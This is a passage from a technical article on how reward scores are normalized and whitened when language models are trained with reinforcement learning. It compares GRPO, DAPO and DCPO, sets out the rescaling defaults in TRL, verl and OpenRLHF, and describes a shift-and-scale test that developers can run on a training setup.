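Suppose a policy generates eight responses per visit, and two, four and six of them pass on the first three visits, then all eight on the fourth. Over all 32 responses, the pass rate is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so A_total is 0.77 for each new response. A_new is zero. The two averages are 0.19 and 0.58, so every new response gets an advantage of +0.19, whereas GRPO would have given it zero.

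The share of responses with a nonzero advantage, averaged over four models, rose from 43.8% under GRPO to 71.8%. This overstates the gain in information, because the eight responses in the example all get the same advantage, so the update reinforces them without distinguishing better from worse.

This table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. DAPO is a GRPO variant that discards groups with identical rewards and samples more prompts to replace them.

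| Model | GRPO | DAPO | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 32.0 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 38.9 | 39.0 |

DCPO also changes how the algorithm limits probability changes and how it averages the loss. Yang and colleagues tested the accumulated statistics alone only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This change brought GRPO close to DAPO's performance, but the table's GRPO and DAPO scores for that model are only 0.8 points apart. The single-change runs also left out the KL penalty, which is another difference if the GRPO baseline kept it.

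The method treats a prompt's rewards as draws from one distribution throughout training. This assumption may be reasonable for pass/fail rewards on problems the model can already sometimes solve. It fits the running example poorly, because the mean raw score rises by three of the starting policy's standard deviations, and old scores soon come from a policy that differs from the current one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) states that historical rewards correctly estimate its own normalizer, a constant for each prompt, only if they came from the same policy that collected the current data.

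*K-Score* (2026) raises a related objection to running means and standard deviations in general, because they depend on a decay rate or window size that developers choose by hand, which causes trouble when rewards shift during learning. The paper instead proposes a Kalman filter, which tracks both an estimate and its uncertainty and gives new data more weight when the uncertainty is high.

### Batch whitening of verifiable rewards

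Verifiable rewards come from checking a response against a known answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, extended them from mathematics to subjects such as medicine and economics, using another language model to judge whether the response matched the known answer. They whitened the rewards over each batch, or set them all to zero if they were identical, and then subtracted a KL penalty with β = 0.01.

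Training the Qwen2.5-7B policy with RLOO and pass/fail judgements from a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 63.0% on mathematics and from 15.0% to 28.1% on the other subjects. Every reinforcement-learning run used whitening, so the experiment shows that whitening is compatible with good results but not that it caused them.

These accuracies also roughly indicate how much the effective KL coefficient changed. If success in training matched test accuracy, the standard deviation of the mathematics rewards fell from 0.50 to 0.48, and a fixed gain would have had almost the same effect as whitening. On the other subjects it rose from 0.36 to 0.45, so whitening made the penalty about 26% stronger in raw units, whereas it weakened the penalty in the running example.

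Whitening did not protect against a poor reward. When Su and colleagues used simple text matching as the reward, accuracy on mathematics peaked at 63.1% with 60,000 training examples and fell to 51.7% with 100,000. With the learned reward model, accuracy reached 65.0% at 100,000 examples.

### What the libraries rescale

Hugging Face's reinforcement-learning library, TRL, has a separate trainer for each algorithm, and their defaults differ. The table gives the PPO and RLOO settings from the version 1.9.0 documentation, and the GRPO settings from the development version that followed 1.6.0. TRL had reached at least version 1.10.0 by December 2026, so developers may need to check the defaults in the release they use. The verl row describes its standard advantage function, and the OpenRLHF row describes REINFORCE++ as published in 2025.

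| Library and setting | Numbers rescaled | Source of the statistics | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL PPO, `whiten_rewards` | Token rewards | Current batch | No |
| TRL PPO, advantage whitening | Advantages | Current batch | Yes |
| TRL RLOO, `normalize_advantages` | Advantages, KL penalty included | One generation batch | No |
| TRL GRPO, `scale_rewards` | Rewards minus the prompt's mean | Each prompt's responses | Yes |
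| verl, PPO advantages | Advantages | Real tokens in the batch | Yes |
| OpenRLHF, REINFORCE++ | Advantages, KL penalty included | Whole batch | Yes |

TRL documents no setting for a frozen gain and bias in these trainers, so a developer who wants them has to build them into the reward model or the reward function.

By default, TRL's PPO trainer uses raw scores with β = 0.05 and rescales only the advantages. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that TRL's code describes this advantage whitening as important. The defaults can work well. In Hugging Face's own benchmark, which left `whiten_rewards` off, the rate at which GPT-4o mini preferred a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries rose from 33.0% to 64.7%. The benchmark had no run with reward whitening for comparison.

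Setting names can be misleading. According to Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the option called `normalize_reward` in versions up to 0.21 always normalized the advantages. Later versions call it `normalize_advantages`.

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents two alternatives to per-prompt scaling. Setting `scale_rewards` to `"none"` only subtracts the prompt's mean reward, while `"batch"` also divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. That standard deviation includes the differences between prompts, which the REINFORCE++ variant with a prompt baseline removes before it calculates the standard deviation. If one prompt's responses score 6 and 4 and another's score −4 and −6, the documented `"batch"` method gives advantages of ±0.2 and the REINFORCE++ variant gives ±1. The trainer's KL coefficient is zero by default, so this difference affects only the size of the updates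 unless a developer turns on the KL penalty.

If a run has several reward functions, the GRPO trainer adds the rewards before scaling them. A reward-model score with a standard deviation of 1.6 would then count eight times as much as a formatting reward with a standard deviation of 0.2. The option `normalize_then_sum` scales each reward separately before adding them.

### The shift-and-scale test

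Settings may not reveal everything a training run does, especially in modified code or in libraries outside the table, such as ms-swift. A developer can find out by changing the raw scores in two simple ways and watching what else changes:

1. Read the configuration and the code between the reward model and the advantages. Note where the KL penalty enters, and look for stored constants, clipping limits and fixed penalties.
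2. Save the policy, the value function, the optimizer state and any running statistics, and fix the random seed.
3. Turn off clipping, fixed penalties and any adaptive KL coefficient, because they react to the size of the scores.
4. Train for a few batches with the original scores. Restart from the saved state with 10 added to every raw score, then restart again with every raw score doubled.
5. In each run, log the mean and standard deviation of the values that the code uses to compute the policy update.

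The developer has to apply the change directly after the reward model's raw output, before any gain and bias, and keep frozen constants unchanged, because measuring them again would cancel the change.

For the starting policy in the running example, the rewards before the KL penalty would have these means and standard deviations. The RLOO row assumes that each prompt has two responses and that half the variance lies between prompts.

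| Treatment of the scores | Original | 10 added | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 and 1.6 | 12.0 and 1.6 | 4.0 and 3.2 |
| Fixed gain and bias | 0 and 1 | 6.25 and 1 | 1.25 and 2 |
| Score whitening | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Other response's score subtracted (RLOO) | 0 and 1.6 | 0 and 1.6 | 0 and 3.2 |
| Whitening within each prompt (GRPO) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Score whitening and per-prompt whitening look the same here. To tell them apart, the developer can add 10 to the scores for only half the prompts. Per-prompt whitening still cancels the change, but score whitening gives those prompts an average reward of about +0.95 and the others about −0.95.

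Running statistics adjust to a shift in scores gradually. Suppose they cover the scores from all earlier batches, and the developer adds 10 to every new score after 100 batches. The average reward first jumps to 6.25, as it would with frozen constants. After another 100 batches, the accumulated mean is 7.0 and the standard deviation is 5.25, so the average reward has fallen to 0.95. With frozen constants, it would still be 6.25 if the policy had not changed.

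Token-reward whitening adds an offset to the tokens before the last one, which should receive only their KL penalties. With 30-token responses, raw scores and OpenAI's version of the whitening, the offset per token is −0.08 originally, +0.22 after the shift and −0.01 after doubling. The test is useful for TRL's `whiten_rewards`, whose documentation doesn't specify whether it keeps the mean.

TRL's standard logs aren't enough for the test. Hugging Face defines `objective/scores` in the PPO trainer as the mean score from the reward model, so it rises by 10 under every scheme. In the GRPO trainer, `reward` and `reward_std` are also computed from the summed rewards before scaling.

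The value function's loss, `loss/value_avg`, is more informative. If the value function predicts the average score correctly before the change, adding 10 raises its mean squared error from 2.56 to 102.56 with raw scores and from 1 to about 40 with the fixed constants. With score whitening, the error stays at 1. TRL limits changes in the predictions to 0.2 per batch by default, so the value function needs at least 50 batches to catch up if the scores are raw and 32 if they are normalized with the fixed constants. Changes in the policy before then may come from this lag, so the developer should compare the runs again afterwards.

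Doubling the scores tests the KL trade-off. With raw scores or a fixed gain, doubling halves the effective KL coefficient in the original units, so the policy should move further from the starting policy over a longer run. With score whitening before the penalty, the KL divergence should follow the same path as it did with the original scores. The GRPO trainer logs the divergence only when β is above zero, so the developer has to set a small positive β for this test.

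Rounding can spoil the comparison if the code stores scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The scores in Hugging Face's sample log, 3.921875 and 6.84375, are both exact bfloat16 values. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so adding 10 to the scores would round away small differences between responses. Converting the scores to 32-bit numbers before adding 10 prevents this.
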